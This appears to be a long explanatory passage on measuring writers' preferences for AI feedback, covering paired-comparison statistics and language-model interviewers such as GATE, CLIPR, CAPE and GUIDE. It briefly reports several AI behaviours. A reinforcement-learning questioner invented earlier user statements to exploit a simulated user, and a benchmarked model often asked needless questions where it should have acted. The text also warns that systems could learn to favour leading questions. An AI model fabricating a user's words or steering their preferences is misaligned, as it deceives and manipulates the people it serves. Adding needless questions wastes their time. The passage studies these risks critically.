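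Finally, each kind of comment should appear on the left half the time, because position can affect choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment chose among four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. For a short session, the designer should fix the split at exactly half and randomise only the order, because tossing a coin for each of 20 pairs gives a split of 14 to 6 or worse about 12% of the time.

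### From choices to a score

Suppose the writer sees 20 pairs, each with a gentle comment (A) and a blunt one (B) making the same point, and she chooses the gentle one 15 times. The Bradley-Terry model turns this count into a score. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) starts from positive weights, so that A's chance of winning is its share of the total:

P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

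Dividing this by B's chance of winning gives the odds, w_A / w_B. If each score s is the natural logarithm of the weight, the log of the odds is the difference between the scores:

ln [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = s_A − s_B

The best estimate is the one that makes the observed choices most probable. If p is the chance that she chooses A, the probability of a particular sequence with 15 As and 5 Bs is p¹⁵(1 − p)⁵. This is highest when 15/p = 5/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.75, so the score difference is ln(15/5), or about 1.10. Multiplying both weights by ten would leave every probability the same, so only the difference between the scores has meaning, and analysts usually set one option's score to zero.

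The scores can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If blunt comments in turn beat sarcastic ones by three to one, the two differences add up to 2.20, and gentle comments should beat sarcastic ones by nine to one. This prediction can fail. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), a review of the statistics, explains that people's choices may run in a circle when the options differ in several respects and a different respect decides each comparison. The writer might prefer A to B for its tone, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A because it is short, and giving each option a single score cannot represent all three preferences.

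Twenty trials give only a rough estimate. The standard error of the difference is √(1/15 + 1/5), or 0.52, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. The chance that she picks the gentle comment could be from 52% to 89%. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many trials, and 80 comparisons is a lot to ask of someone who came to revise an essay. If she had chosen the gentle comment every time, the formula would give ln(20/0), which is infinite. One correction that Cattelan cites amounts here to adding half a choice to each side, which gives a score of ln(20.5/0.5), or 3.7.

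These intervals are also calculated as if the 20 choices were independent. A person's mood and whatever she has just read affect all the choices she makes at one time, so 20 choices spread over a month are better evidence about her than 20 made in one sitting.

Modelling ties requires one more number, a threshold that the difference has to exceed before a person expresses any preference. Cattelan illustrates this with 303 students in Vienna who compared universities for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. When Cattelan split the ties evenly between the two, the model gave London a 66% chance of winning. With a threshold, it gave 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference. The ranking of the universities stayed the same, but it can change when ties are common. Many developers drop ties because the basic formula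 can't represent them. *TODO* (2024), which proposes a three-way model for training, argues that dropping ties loses information and that forcing each tie one way teaches the system a false preference.

### One person who wavers, or two camps

On a random-utility interpretation of the writer's score of 1.10, each comment has a steady worth to her plus a part that varies with her attention and mood, and she picks whichever is worth more to her at that moment. Louis Thurstone built a model of this kind in 1927 with normally distributed variation, and using a logistic distribution instead gives the Bradley-Terry model. Her five blunt choices are then informative because they show that she values the two kinds of comment fairly similarly. The score measures the difference in value relative to how much her judgments vary, so if she clicks carelessly, her score will shrink even though she likes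 gentle comments as much as before. But as Ghafouri and colleagues warn, a person with no view, or one swayed by the order of the options, could produce the same count.

Now suppose that 20 writers make one choice each. Fifteen of them would always choose the gentle comment and five would always choose the blunt one. The probability of the data is again p¹⁵(1 − p)⁵ and the difference is again 1.10. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, for any given set of comparisons, the model's likelihood depends only on how many times each option wins. But a difference of 1.10 doesn't describe any of these writers, and if the developer trains one assistant on it, the five who always want blunt comments will tend to get gentle ones.

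Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can tell such cases apart, and that hidden ties are a further possibility. Ten writers might firmly prefer gentle comments while ten have no preference and click at random, which also gives 15 to 5 on average. The cases come apart when the designer asks the same people twice. For large groups in these proportions, their formulas give:

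| Who is answering | Share choosing gentle | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing gentle 75% of the time | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Three-quarters always choose gentle, one-quarter always choose blunt | 75% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Half always choose gentle, half click at random | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |

Asking the same question repeatedly can't distinguish a writer torn evenly between the two comments from one who doesn't care, because both will contradict themselves equally often. Only a "no preference" button can separate them. This matters because the designer can average out wavering, but should ask people without a preference something else. If writers split into two camps that prefer different comments, the designer should give each camp its own settings.

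The proofs rely on idealised behaviour. They assume that a person's second answer to a repeated comparison doesn't depend on her first once her underlying tendency is fixed, which fails if she remembers what she clicked. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data. The designer needs to add only a few repeats to the ordinary comparisons.

### Separating quality from position

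The designer can also split the same 20 choices by where the gentle comment appeared:

| Position of the gentle comment | Chose gentle | Chose blunt | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 1 | ln(9/1) = 2.20 |
| Right | 6 | 4 | ln(6/4) = 0.41 |

Let q be the difference in quality, meaning how much she favours the gentle comment over the other, and let b be the advantage of being on the left. The log odds of choosing the gentle comment are q + b when it is on the left and q − b when it is on the right. So q is half the sum of the two figures in the table, about 1.30, and b is half their difference, about 0.90. Cattelan describes a term like b for home advantage in sport.

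A quality difference of 1.30 means that she would choose the gentle comment 79% of the time if position gave neither comment an advantage. That is a little higher than the 75% in the raw count, because averaging a strong result with a weak one understates the difference on the log-odds scale. But the position effect is uncertain, since a gap at least as large as 9 against 6 would occur about 30% of the time even if position made no difference. The designer should balance the positions from the start rather than rely on correcting for them later.

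The effect of position can't be corrected for unless the positions are balanced. If the gentle comment had always been on the left, the designer would have seen only the first row and attributed the whole 2.20 to tone. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well people and models judge persuasion, has a milder version of this problem. The correct answer came second in most of the items its human annotators saw, so a tendency to pick the second option could reflect good judgment or habit.

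The order in which two options appear can change individual choices even when its average effect is near zero. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) showed a model pairs of statements in both orders. In one of its two studies, 8.5% of the verdicts changed with the order, but the average bias was almost nil because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), models acting as judges kept only 64.8% of their verdicts after a swap. These figures come from models and may not hold for people, but a designer with human data should also count reversals as well as calculate the average effect.

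### Scoring features instead of comments

A score for one comment is of little use once the writer has dealt with it. To predict which of two new comments she will choose, the designer needs to know which features she responds to. The model then replaces each comment's score with a weighted sum of its features, so the log odds of her choosing one comment over the other are the weighted sum of the differences between their features. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) fitted such a model to each participant's choices between hypothetical kidney patients who differed in eight ways, including years on the waiting list and number of dependants. Participants made 60 choices in each session, including some repeats, which a later section discusses.

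In an example with invented weights, each extra point of bluntness on a five-point scale lowers the writer's score for a comment by 0.6, and each extra 50 words lowers it by 0.4. Comment A has a bluntness of 1 and is 100 words long, while comment B has a bluntness of 3 and is 50 words long. A scores 1.2 higher than B for being gentler and 0.4 lower for being longer, so it scores 0.8 higher overall, and the writer should choose it about 69% of the time.

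The designer can estimate the two weights separately only if bluntness and length vary independently in the pairs. If every blunt comment is also short, her choices fit a dislike of bluntness and a liking for length equally well. If she likes moderate bluntness but dislikes both extremes, a straight line will also misrepresent her preference, and the model needs a curve.

A fact about the person cancels out of the model unless it changes how she responds to the options. The writer's tiredness is the same for both comments, so it can't by itself make her prefer one, but it can make bluntness matter more to her choice. In the Vienna data, for example, students who knew Italian were more likely to choose Milan.

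### Choosing the next pair

The designer can save the writer's time by choosing each pair based on her earlier answers. Each choice gives at most one bit of information, as *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. Ranking ten comments by comparing every pair takes 45 choices, while an efficient sorting method needs at most 22. Sorting only works if each answer is available before the next question and her answers never conflict, which is unlikely if she wavers.

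A method that allows for inconsistent answers considers several explanations of a person's preferences and looks for a pair of outputs for which they predict different choices. Suppose the designer thinks the writer's main dislike is equally likely to be bluntness or length. Under the first explanation, she would choose a long, gentle comment over a short, blunt one 90% of the time, and under the second only 10% of the time. If she picks the gentle one, the probability of the first explanation rises from 50% to 90%. A choice between a short, gentle comment and a long, blunt one would teach the designer nothing, because she is equally likely to pick the short, gentle one under either explanation. Two comments that are equally blunt and equally long would also teach the designer nothing, even though her answer would be unpredictable. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization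 with Pairwise Comparison* (2021) develops a similar method, which chooses each pair to reduce uncertainty about a user in as few trials as possible.

This efficiency depends on the list of explanations including the right one. If she minds being told things she already knows, a method that tests only for bluntness and length will never show her a pair that reveals it. Some of the pairs should therefore be chosen at random. As the estimates improve, the informative pairs also tend to be the ones she finds hardest to decide between, and small features of the screen can most affect her choice on those pairs.

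### Ratings against rankings

A designer could have the writer rate each comment separately instead of comparing pairs. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the two formats give the same result, using 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Some crowdworkers rated each response from 1 to 7, while others chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into rankings, so a response rated 5 beat one rated 4, and equal ratings counted as a tie.

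Ratings and direct comparisons gave the same verdict for only 40.6% of the pairs, which Bansal and colleagues report as disagreement on about 60% of the data. Most of the disagreements, 45.0% of all pairs, were a tie in one format and a winner in the other. In another 14.2%, the formats gave opposite winners. Ties were more common in the ratings (40.8%) than in the direct comparisons (30.9%), as one would expect, since two responses can both deserve a 6 even if one is slightly better.

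Different people also did the two tasks, 13 in each group, so the study doesn't show individuals reversing themselves as the gamblers in Las Vegas did. Bansal and colleagues report that the people who compared pairs agreed with one another 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the ratings and the comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. On this measure, changing the format lowered agreement about as much as changing the person did. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares one person with a panel of three and the second compares two panels. Panels should agree better than individuals do, so the format probably had some effect, but the 60% figure greatly overstates it.

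Human evaluations of finished systems provide better evidence of a format effect. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When human judges compared these picks with a reference model's responses, the comparison-trained version improved on the untuned model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained version by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0. A developer who evaluated the systems only by comparison would conclude that comparison data are much better for training, even though ratings would show almost no difference.

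Bansal and colleagues also found that pairs with inconsistent verdicts tended to have closer ratings. If one comment is plainly wrong, either format will reveal it. The format matters more when the writer chooses between two competent comments that differ in tone, the choice her designer most wants to understand.

### How the question and the training change choices

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately changed the comparison screen. Participants learned the scoring of a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a goal, then chose between short clips of the vehicle's path. A person could reasonably compare clips by the points earned within each or by how far each falls short of the best possible play. By the second measure, a clip of a vehicle driving towards the goal can rank above one in which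 the vehicle earns more points on its way to a dead end. Everyone learned the same scoring and was randomly assigned a version of the screen or training, so differences between the groups are good evidence of the versions' effects.

| What changed | People per group | Shift towards points in the clip | Shift towards best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen displayed the relevant figure for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
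| Participants learned to calculate the figure | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Participants learned in one game and chose in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Only the question changed | 9 | Small | Not significant |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues never told the first group to use the displayed figures, but seeing them on the screen was enough to influence people's choices. Printing "helpfulness: 8/10" beside one of the writer's comments would likely have the same effect, so a designer should leave it off.

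The wording of the question had a weaker effect. Compared with a control group asked "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly towards counting points (p < 0.05), while asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a third wording significantly moved people towards a standard it was not meant to promote. These tests treat every choice as a separate observation, although each person made dozens, so the significant results are probably less secure than they look. The study shows that wording can matter and that its effect is hard to predict, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for comments on an essay.

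Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful, because a reward model learns better from people who choose the way its formula assumes. That makes sense when there is a known standard, as there was in the game, but the writer has no such standard for tone. If the designer trains her with examples of "good" comments, her later choices may show mainly how well she learned the designer's taste. On the construction account, she may not have had a fixed preference before the training.

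### When to use a comparison

Comparison suits complete outputs that people could realistically receive, especially when they can see the difference more easily than they can describe it. It can also separate items that would get the same score on a rating scale, as Cattelan points out. If the writer would give two comments 6 out of 7 each, the designer will learn more by asking her to choose between them.

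However, these choices show only which output a person prefers, not whether she likes either one. Cattelan notes that two people can make identical choices when one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. Adding a "neither" button helps, as does asking after each choice, "Would you want the assistant to show you this comment?" If she usually answers no, her high score for gentle comments means only that she finds them less bad than the alternatives.

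Comparisons also leave out people's reasons. REPA collects some of them by asking people which chatbot did better on each type of error and what their overall impression was. The writer could similarly say which comment was more accurate, which was easier to act on, and which she would rather receive. If she calls the blunt comment more accurate but still picks the gentle one, the designer learns of a conflict that her choice alone would not have shown.

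HelpSteer3 asks annotators to justify their choice in 10 to 50 written words and to avoid phrases such as "I think that". A designer working with a single writer should drop the rule against such phrases, since the aim is to learn what she thinks. However, she composes her explanation on request, and Wu found in a study of choice blindness that people sometimes justify an option they rejected.

Designers can also have a language model infer people's reasons from their choices. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) gives an example in which a user prefers a one-line function and the model infers that the user likes conciseness. But the user may have picked that function because it was the one that worked. A designer who infers that the writer likes "warmth" should test this on new pairs in which the warmer comment is sometimes less accurate.

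When a writer chooses between two comments from an assistant, her choice can't show that she wants it to leave the paragraph about her father's illness alone. She can click "neither", but somebody still has to ask her why.

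## Letting a language model ask the questions

When a writer clicks "neither", a language model can ask her why, read her answer and decide what to ask next, which a designer couldn't do in person for every writer. But a question can also give her an idea she didn't already have, and no designer has checked the wording of questions the model writes itself.

### The interview as a loop

Systems of this kind differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same steps. For the essayist they might go like this:

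1. Guess. Before the first question, the system assumes something about the writer, if only what most writers want. The designer might set even odds that she wants to hear serious objections on the night she finishes a draft.

2. Question. The system looks for something that affects its task and that she hasn't settled yet. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, describe a system called CLIPR, which reads a set of example tasks and lists the ways in which the options differ that the conversation has not covered. For comments on drafts, the list might include tone, length and timing.

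3. Interpretation. "Depends how tired I am" is neither yes nor no. The language model has to turn it into something usable, such as a rule that applies only late at night, and it may get this wrong. The system should keep her exact words.

4. Update. The system revises its odds, or adds the exchange to a transcript that it reads before writing each comment.

5. Stopping. The designer can limit the time or the number of questions, or end the interview when further answers would no longer change what the assistant does. CLIPR lets the language model decide when it has heard enough, which is convenient but means that it can stop too early without anyone noticing.

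6. Summary. The writer reads what the system has concluded and corrects it.

The summary matters because the system can misinterpret answers in small ways. CLIPR writes its conclusions as a numbered list of rules. One participant said to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR turned this into a rule to avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch. For someone who eats at noon, that rule would exclude coffee two hours too early, but they could fix it in seconds if the system showed it to them. However, the essayist could accept a plausible line about herself that she had never considered. The summary should therefore separate what she said from what the system inferred, and let her mark a line as undecided.

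### Open questions, yes-or-no questions and invented cases

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model ask three kinds of question. Here is how each might look for the essayist:

| Kind of question | Invented example | Main use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "What do you want from comments on a first draft?" | Finds wishes the designer didn't think of | Takes effort, and the answer may be vague |
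| Yes or no | "Should the assistant comment on unfinished paragraphs?" | Settles one point quickly | Covers only what the model thought to ask |
| Invented case | "Your ending contradicts your second paragraph and the essay is due in an hour. Should the assistant tell you?" | Finds exceptions to a general rule | She has to imagine how she would feel |

In practice the kinds of question overlap, because people can say more than a question requires. Li and colleagues let participants answer at any length. When the model generated a case about stealing a loaf of bread from a large company, one participant replied that stealing it to feed their family would probably be fine, but stealing it to get back at the company would not. A "yes" would not have shown that the motive mattered. Similarly, if the essayist says that the assistant should tell her about the contradiction "but not if it's just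 that the ending is weak", she has also explained which kinds of problem she wants to hear about.

An interview can use all three. An open question at the start lets her raise something before the model has suggested any topics. Yes-or-no questions can then settle details, and invented cases can test whether she stands by her general statements when they become inconvenient.

### GATE and its five-minute interviews

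Li and colleagues call their approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Much of the later work on interviewing by language models cites it or uses it as a baseline. Li and colleagues recruited 388 people, with 19 to 31 for each combination of topic and method. The topics were which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like email addresses. People disagree about all three, so a model can't do well by giving everyone the same answers.

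Each participant spent up to five minutes on one method and then answered yes or no to test items. In the GATE groups, GPT-4 asked the questions. GPT-4 also read each transcript and estimated the probability that the participant would say yes to each item. Li and colleagues scored each method by how much the transcript raised the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answers.

One comparison group wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For the article topic, two other groups labelled existing news articles. The system chose one group's articles at random and spread the other's across 15 clusters of similar articles. These comparisons show whether interviewing people works better than having them describe their preferences or label examples.

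GATE did better than the written paragraphs in six of ten settings on the final score, and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewards learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs in every setting, although the bread topic had too few participants to establish this. Open questions worked particularly well for articles, significantly outperforming both kinds of labelling. For email addresses, only the invented cases were significantly better than knowing nothing about the person. The results support asking questions, but they don't show that one kind is best for every topic.

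For email addresses, the written paragraphs made the predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. This may be noise, but some people also described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". The essayist might likewise write "never praise me" and then choose comments that open with a compliment.

On a 1-to-7 scale of mental demand, participants generally rated interviews no higher than writing a paragraph, and they tended to rate yes-or-no questions and invented cases lower. People who wrote paragraphs overestimated how much they had covered. After they saw the test items, their average rating of their own coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for the bread topic. An essayist who fills in a box marked "Describe the feedback you want" will probably also overestimate how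 much she has said.

### Did the interviews change people's answers?

To check whether GPT-4's interviews had shifted people's preferences, Li and colleagues compared the people it had interviewed with the people who had written paragraphs. For each test item, they plotted the share of each group that said yes. The shares were similar, and they concluded that the interviews had not shifted preferences.

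This is good evidence against a large shift in one direction. If the interviews had made people much more tolerant of theft, for example, the interviewed group would have said yes more often across many of the bread items. The evidence about individual items is weaker because only 30 people wrote paragraphs about the bread topic, compared with 91 who were interviewed. On an evenly split item, the two groups could differ by about 20 percentage points by chance. Both groups had also just put their preferences into words, so the comparison can't show whether doing that changes people's answers. Nor would it detect shifts in opposite directions that cancel out.

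Another problem is that participants labelled the items straight after the interview, when they could still remember what they had said. They could also look back at the transcript. Li and colleagues told them to ignore it if it conflicted with their intuition, but couldn't verify that they did. Someone who told the model that theft is wrong unless a child is hungry might apply that rule to the test items because they had just stated it. The scores show that GPT-4 could predict what people would say a few minutes later, but they don't show whether people would say the same a week later. Those later answers matter more for the essayist, who complained a month after she set up the assistant.

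### Choosing the question that tells the most

GATE prompts a language model to ask the most informative question it can. Bayesian question selection instead calculates how informative each question would be, using a principle that can also select pairs of outputs to compare.

Suppose half of writers want serious objections the same night and half want to wait until morning. The system doesn't know which type the essayist is. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is

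H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability that she wants objections the same night. With p = 0.5, this gives one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

One possible question is "If your ending contradicted your second paragraph, would you want to know tonight?" Suppose the answer matches the writer's type 90% of the time. Whichever answer she gives, the system can then be 90% sure of her type. The remaining uncertainty is H(0.9), or about 0.47 bits, so the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information. Another question is "Do you read your drafts aloud?" If its answer matches her type only 60% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is H(0.6), or about 0.97 bits, and the answer provides only about 0.03 bits. The system should ask about the contradiction because the answer provides about 18 times as much information.

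When different answers to a question would leave different amounts of uncertainty, the system averages those amounts, weighting each by the probability of its answer. It recalculates after every answer, since a question that was useful at the start may add almost nothing once the user has answered a similar one.

### Why a suggested preference looks like a discovered one

The 90% figure has to come from somewhere. Suppose the designer gets it by asking 100 writers about the contradiction and then, a few minutes later, letting them choose when to receive a set of objections:

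| Answer to the question | Chose tonight | Chose tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, tell me tonight | 45 | 5 |
| No, not tonight | 5 | 45 |

On the reporting account, 50 of these writers already wanted objections the same night, and 45 of them said so. On the construction account, perhaps none of them had thought about it until the question made half of them imagine an editor finding the mistake and the other half imagine a ruined evening. They answered accordingly, and 90% then chose in line with their answers.

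Both accounts produce the same table, and therefore the same information gain of 0.53 bits. Information gain measures how well the answer predicts the choice, whether the answer came from an existing preference or the question created a preference that lasted long enough to affect the choice. A system that learns from such data which questions are informative could come to favour suggestive questions, because people tend to stick to what they have just said.

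Comparing groups might not reveal the difference either. Half the writers choose "tonight" under both explanations, so a check like the one in GATE would show no shift. The designer needs data from outside the interview. She could record which objections each writer opens straight away before the interview, then check whether the answers match. She could also run the rewording check, mentioning the editor in the question for a random half of the writers and a good night's sleep for the rest.

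Language models can easily write leading questions without anyone intending it. One of CLIPR's questions asked whether the user preferred healthier snacks, like fruit, or "indulgent" ones, like cookies. The user chose the healthier ones and mentioned being on a diet, so the preference may well have been real. But "indulgent" makes cookies sound like a lapse, which might sway someone without a firm view. Asking "fruit or cookies?" would have removed the hint. Some dialogues deliberately prompt people to reconsider what they want, but a system meant to record an existing preference shouldn't do so by accident.

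### Adaptive questioning in 2026

A real assistant has to learn about many preferences from a few answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system that learns from other users which preferences tend to go together. CAPE starts with average preferences for the task. It then asks the question whose answer would reveal most about the new user's overall type, updates its estimate, and repeats. After five questions, it predicts the user's preference on all 15 criteria, including those it never asked about. In one illustration, if a user strongly rejects a conversational tone, CAPE next asks about formal definitions; if the user likes it, CAPE asks about humour.

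Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on simulated users with problems in medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning. On their scale, a response written with no knowledge of the user scores 0 and one written from the user's full profile scores 100. CAPE averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for a language model trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions.

However, a third method asked no questions and gave everyone a response based on average preferences. Its average score was about 75.5, better than the reinforcement-learning system's and only about five points below CAPE's. Most of CAPE's score therefore comes from information about what users generally want. Choosing questions adaptively instead of at random saved about one question per user.

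Relying on the population like this works less well for unusual users. If most writers who want short comments also want gentle ones, the essayist might ask only for short comments and get gentle ones too. This is a good reason to label inferred preferences in the summary.

GUIDE, a system by Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), chooses what kind of question to ask as well as what to ask about. It can ask the user to compare two options, confirm a rule, or say which of two considerations matters more, and it can also interpret free text. It first looks for considerations that matter to the user, then estimates how much each one matters. It stops once its ranking of the options has stayed stable for several rounds and further checks support its recommendation.

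Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors choosing among 75 portfolios, with 50 runs for each investor. They measured regret, or how much worse the recommended portfolio was than the best one, judged by the investor's hidden preferences. Average regret fell from 0.278 after the first question to 0.038 after the fifth, when it was more than 90% lower than with the two earlier methods. After the fifth question, GUIDE's recommendations sometimes got worse. For two of the investors, a version that only asked for comparisons ended up with lower regret than the full system. More variety in the questions seems to help most in a short interview.

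CLIPR's main difference from GATE is that it stores rules instead of a transcript. Hyk and Saisubramanian compared the two on three datasets of ambiguous requests, where several actions would satisfy the request but the user prefers one of them. CLIPR picked the preferred action more often on all three:

| Dataset | CLIPR | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| AmbiK | 83.3% | 64.0% |
| Housekeep | 47.8% | 33.8% |
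| Mobile manipulation | 67.1% | 60.3% |

These are averages across several language models. The results varied a good deal between models, so the seven-point difference in the last row is not very reliable. In a separate study with 30 people, CLIPR also outperformed the comparison methods, and participants said it took less effort than giving continual feedback.

CLIPR keeps monitoring its accuracy after the interview. If accuracy drops unexpectedly, it can ask another question and propose a new rule, but it accepts the rule only if accuracy on decisions it has already processed doesn't fall. This protects good rules from one careless answer. But Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay the same while the system is in use. Suppose instead that the essayist has accepted three weeks of gentle comments and now wants blunt ones. A "be blunt" rule would get most of those earlier decisions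 wrong, so CLIPR could reject it even though it describes what she wants now.

### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes time, so sometimes the assistant should guess instead. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses this tradeoff using a simple model with two types of user. Each user has a set of yes-or-no preferences that mostly match their type, but each preference has some chance of differing. The assistant scores a point for each preference it gets right and loses a point for each question it asks.

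Suppose a system has to predict six of a writer's preferences about comments, and writers are split evenly between the types. Without asking, it gets three right on average. If each preference departs from the writer's type 10% of the time, asking one question raises the expected score to 4.1, even after subtracting the penalty for asking, because the answer helps a lot in predicting the other five preferences. If the rate is 40%, the answer helps little with the others, so asking lowers the expected score to 2.6 and the system should guess instead.

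Now suppose that 90% of writers belong to one type, and that each preference again differs from the writer's type 10% of the time. Guessing that everyone belongs to the majority scores 4.92 on average, while asking one question scores 4.1, so a system that maximises the average score never asks. Writers in the majority then have 5.4 of their six preferences met on average, while writers in the minority have only 0.6 met.

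Park and colleagues show that a designer who cares about the worst-served users will sometimes want to ask more questions. They illustrate this with existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, treating each person's top two as liked and deducting 0.3 points for each question. Four questions gave the best average result, but nine or all ten were better for a designer with a strong aversion to inequality. The system looked up the answers in the rankings instead of asking people, so the study can't show how tired or careless people would be by the tenth question.

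A question is also unnecessary if every possible answer would lead to the same action. If the essayist has misspelled an editor's name, the assistant should point it out whether she likes gentle comments or blunt ones. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test for language models. A model should act when one action would be acceptable whatever the user prefers, and ask only when each possible preference can be met but no single action meets them all. If the request is impossible, the model should propose changing it.

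The benchmark has 4,320 problems about scheduling, choosing apartments, allocating objects and matching people. Exact solvers determine the right decision for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of them. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it should simply have acted. Those problems made up half the benchmark, so it got about 14% of them wrong, compared with under 1% of the problems where it needed to ask or propose a change.

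Some of this seems to depend on how the prompt describes the required response. In a second set of problems, *Ask, Relax, or Act?* paired cases that looked alike but called for different decisions. Astra got both cases in a pair right 76.7% of the time with the original instructions, and 98.3% of the time with instructions that spelled out exactly what each kind of response had to contain. A designer whose assistant asks too much should therefore try clearer instructions before training a new model. The benchmark has no human users, so it doesn't measure how annoying people would find the extra questions.

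Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, value a question by how much its answer should improve the result, which can differ from how much the answer reveals. Asking whether the essayist uses British spelling might provide a full bit of information, but the answer is useless if the assistant only comments on her arguments. Asking whether she wants objections tonight could be more useful, even if the answer reveals less, because it changes what the assistant does.

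*Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that responses to a system's questions seemed to vary more between users than between tasks. In a follow-up, three people used the system for three days and then saw a profile of how they apparently liked to be questioned. This sample is too small to show how such preferences develop, but the essayist's summary could include a similar line, such as "You skip questions when you are close to a deadline", which she could correct.

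### Simulated users and real ones

Both Bose and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues tested their systems only on simulated users, which are usually language models that answer questions according to a hidden set of preferences. Simulated users are cheap to run, and because the designer knows their preferences, she can measure how quickly a system finds them. But those preferences are fixed in advance. A simulated essayist who is set up to want gentle comments will still want them after an editor rejects her essay. A suggestive question can't give her a new preference either, so these tests can't show whether an interview creates preferences in real people.

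The simulation may also share the system's assumptions. GUIDE models a person's preferences as a weighted sum of considerations, and Tiwari and colleagues gave their simulated investors hidden preferences of the same general form. Success in this test shows that GUIDE can recover such weights through conversation, but not that real investors' preferences take this form.

Systems can learn to exploit simulated users too. Bose and colleagues first tried a cooperative simulated user that elaborated on its answers. The reinforcement-learning system began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user went along with them, so Bose and colleagues switched to simulated users that answer briefly and volunteer nothing. The simulation doesn't show whether a real writer would object to an invented quotation or politely accept it.

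Li and colleagues tested how well simulation could replace their participants by having GPT-4 play people with assigned biographies, moral theories or email rules. For articles and email addresses, the methods that worked better on simulated people generally worked better on real ones. That wasn't true for the bread topic, probably in part because real moral views are more complicated than an instruction to follow "a Kantian code of ethics". How much criticism a writer wants probably falls between an email rule and a moral view in complexity, so a designer shouldn't assume that a simulation will get it right.

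Pranav M R and colleagues tested the same assistant on simulated users and people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and trained a small language model to recover the missing details by questioning a simulated user who knew the full description. With patient simulated users and one question allowed per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% for the untrained model. Without questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained model 14.8%, so almost all the improvement came from asking better questions.

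In the preregistered study that followed, 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they wanted. Each person used both the trained and the untrained model. With the trained model, they gave 2.81 answers per round on average, compared with 4.90 with the untrained model, and the resulting images matched the photographs better. Rounds were also shorter (about 440 seconds compared with 534). But the questions and answers were longer, so people read and wrote more words in total (267 compared with 195).

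The trained model's advantage was smaller with people. Across four measures of similarity, it was between 0.014 and 0.034 with people, compared with between 0.040 and 0.195 with simulated users. The two tests differed because people wrote their own requests, which were often already detailed. The simulation's impatient users also stopped at random, but Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that real people stop once they feel they have said enough.

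This is the strongest evidence here that training on simulated users can help real ones. But it applies to people who know what they want, since participants could look at the photograph throughout. The essayist has no example of the ideal comment to check her answers against. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain or changing preferences would need further tests.

A study can also include real people without testing whether a system has learned their preferences. The assistant in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) was trained on simulated people, and 34 real participants preferred its personalised responses in 62% of comparisons. But the responses were personalised to simulated people whose preferences the participants hadn't seen. The result suggests that personalised responses are often more appealing, not that the system knew what these participants wanted. *After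 Talking with 1,000 Personas* concludes that learning from a population can show which dimensions matter, but not what a particular person prefers. For example, a simulation might correctly predict that writers differ over bluntness without helping the system decide how blunt to be with the essayist.

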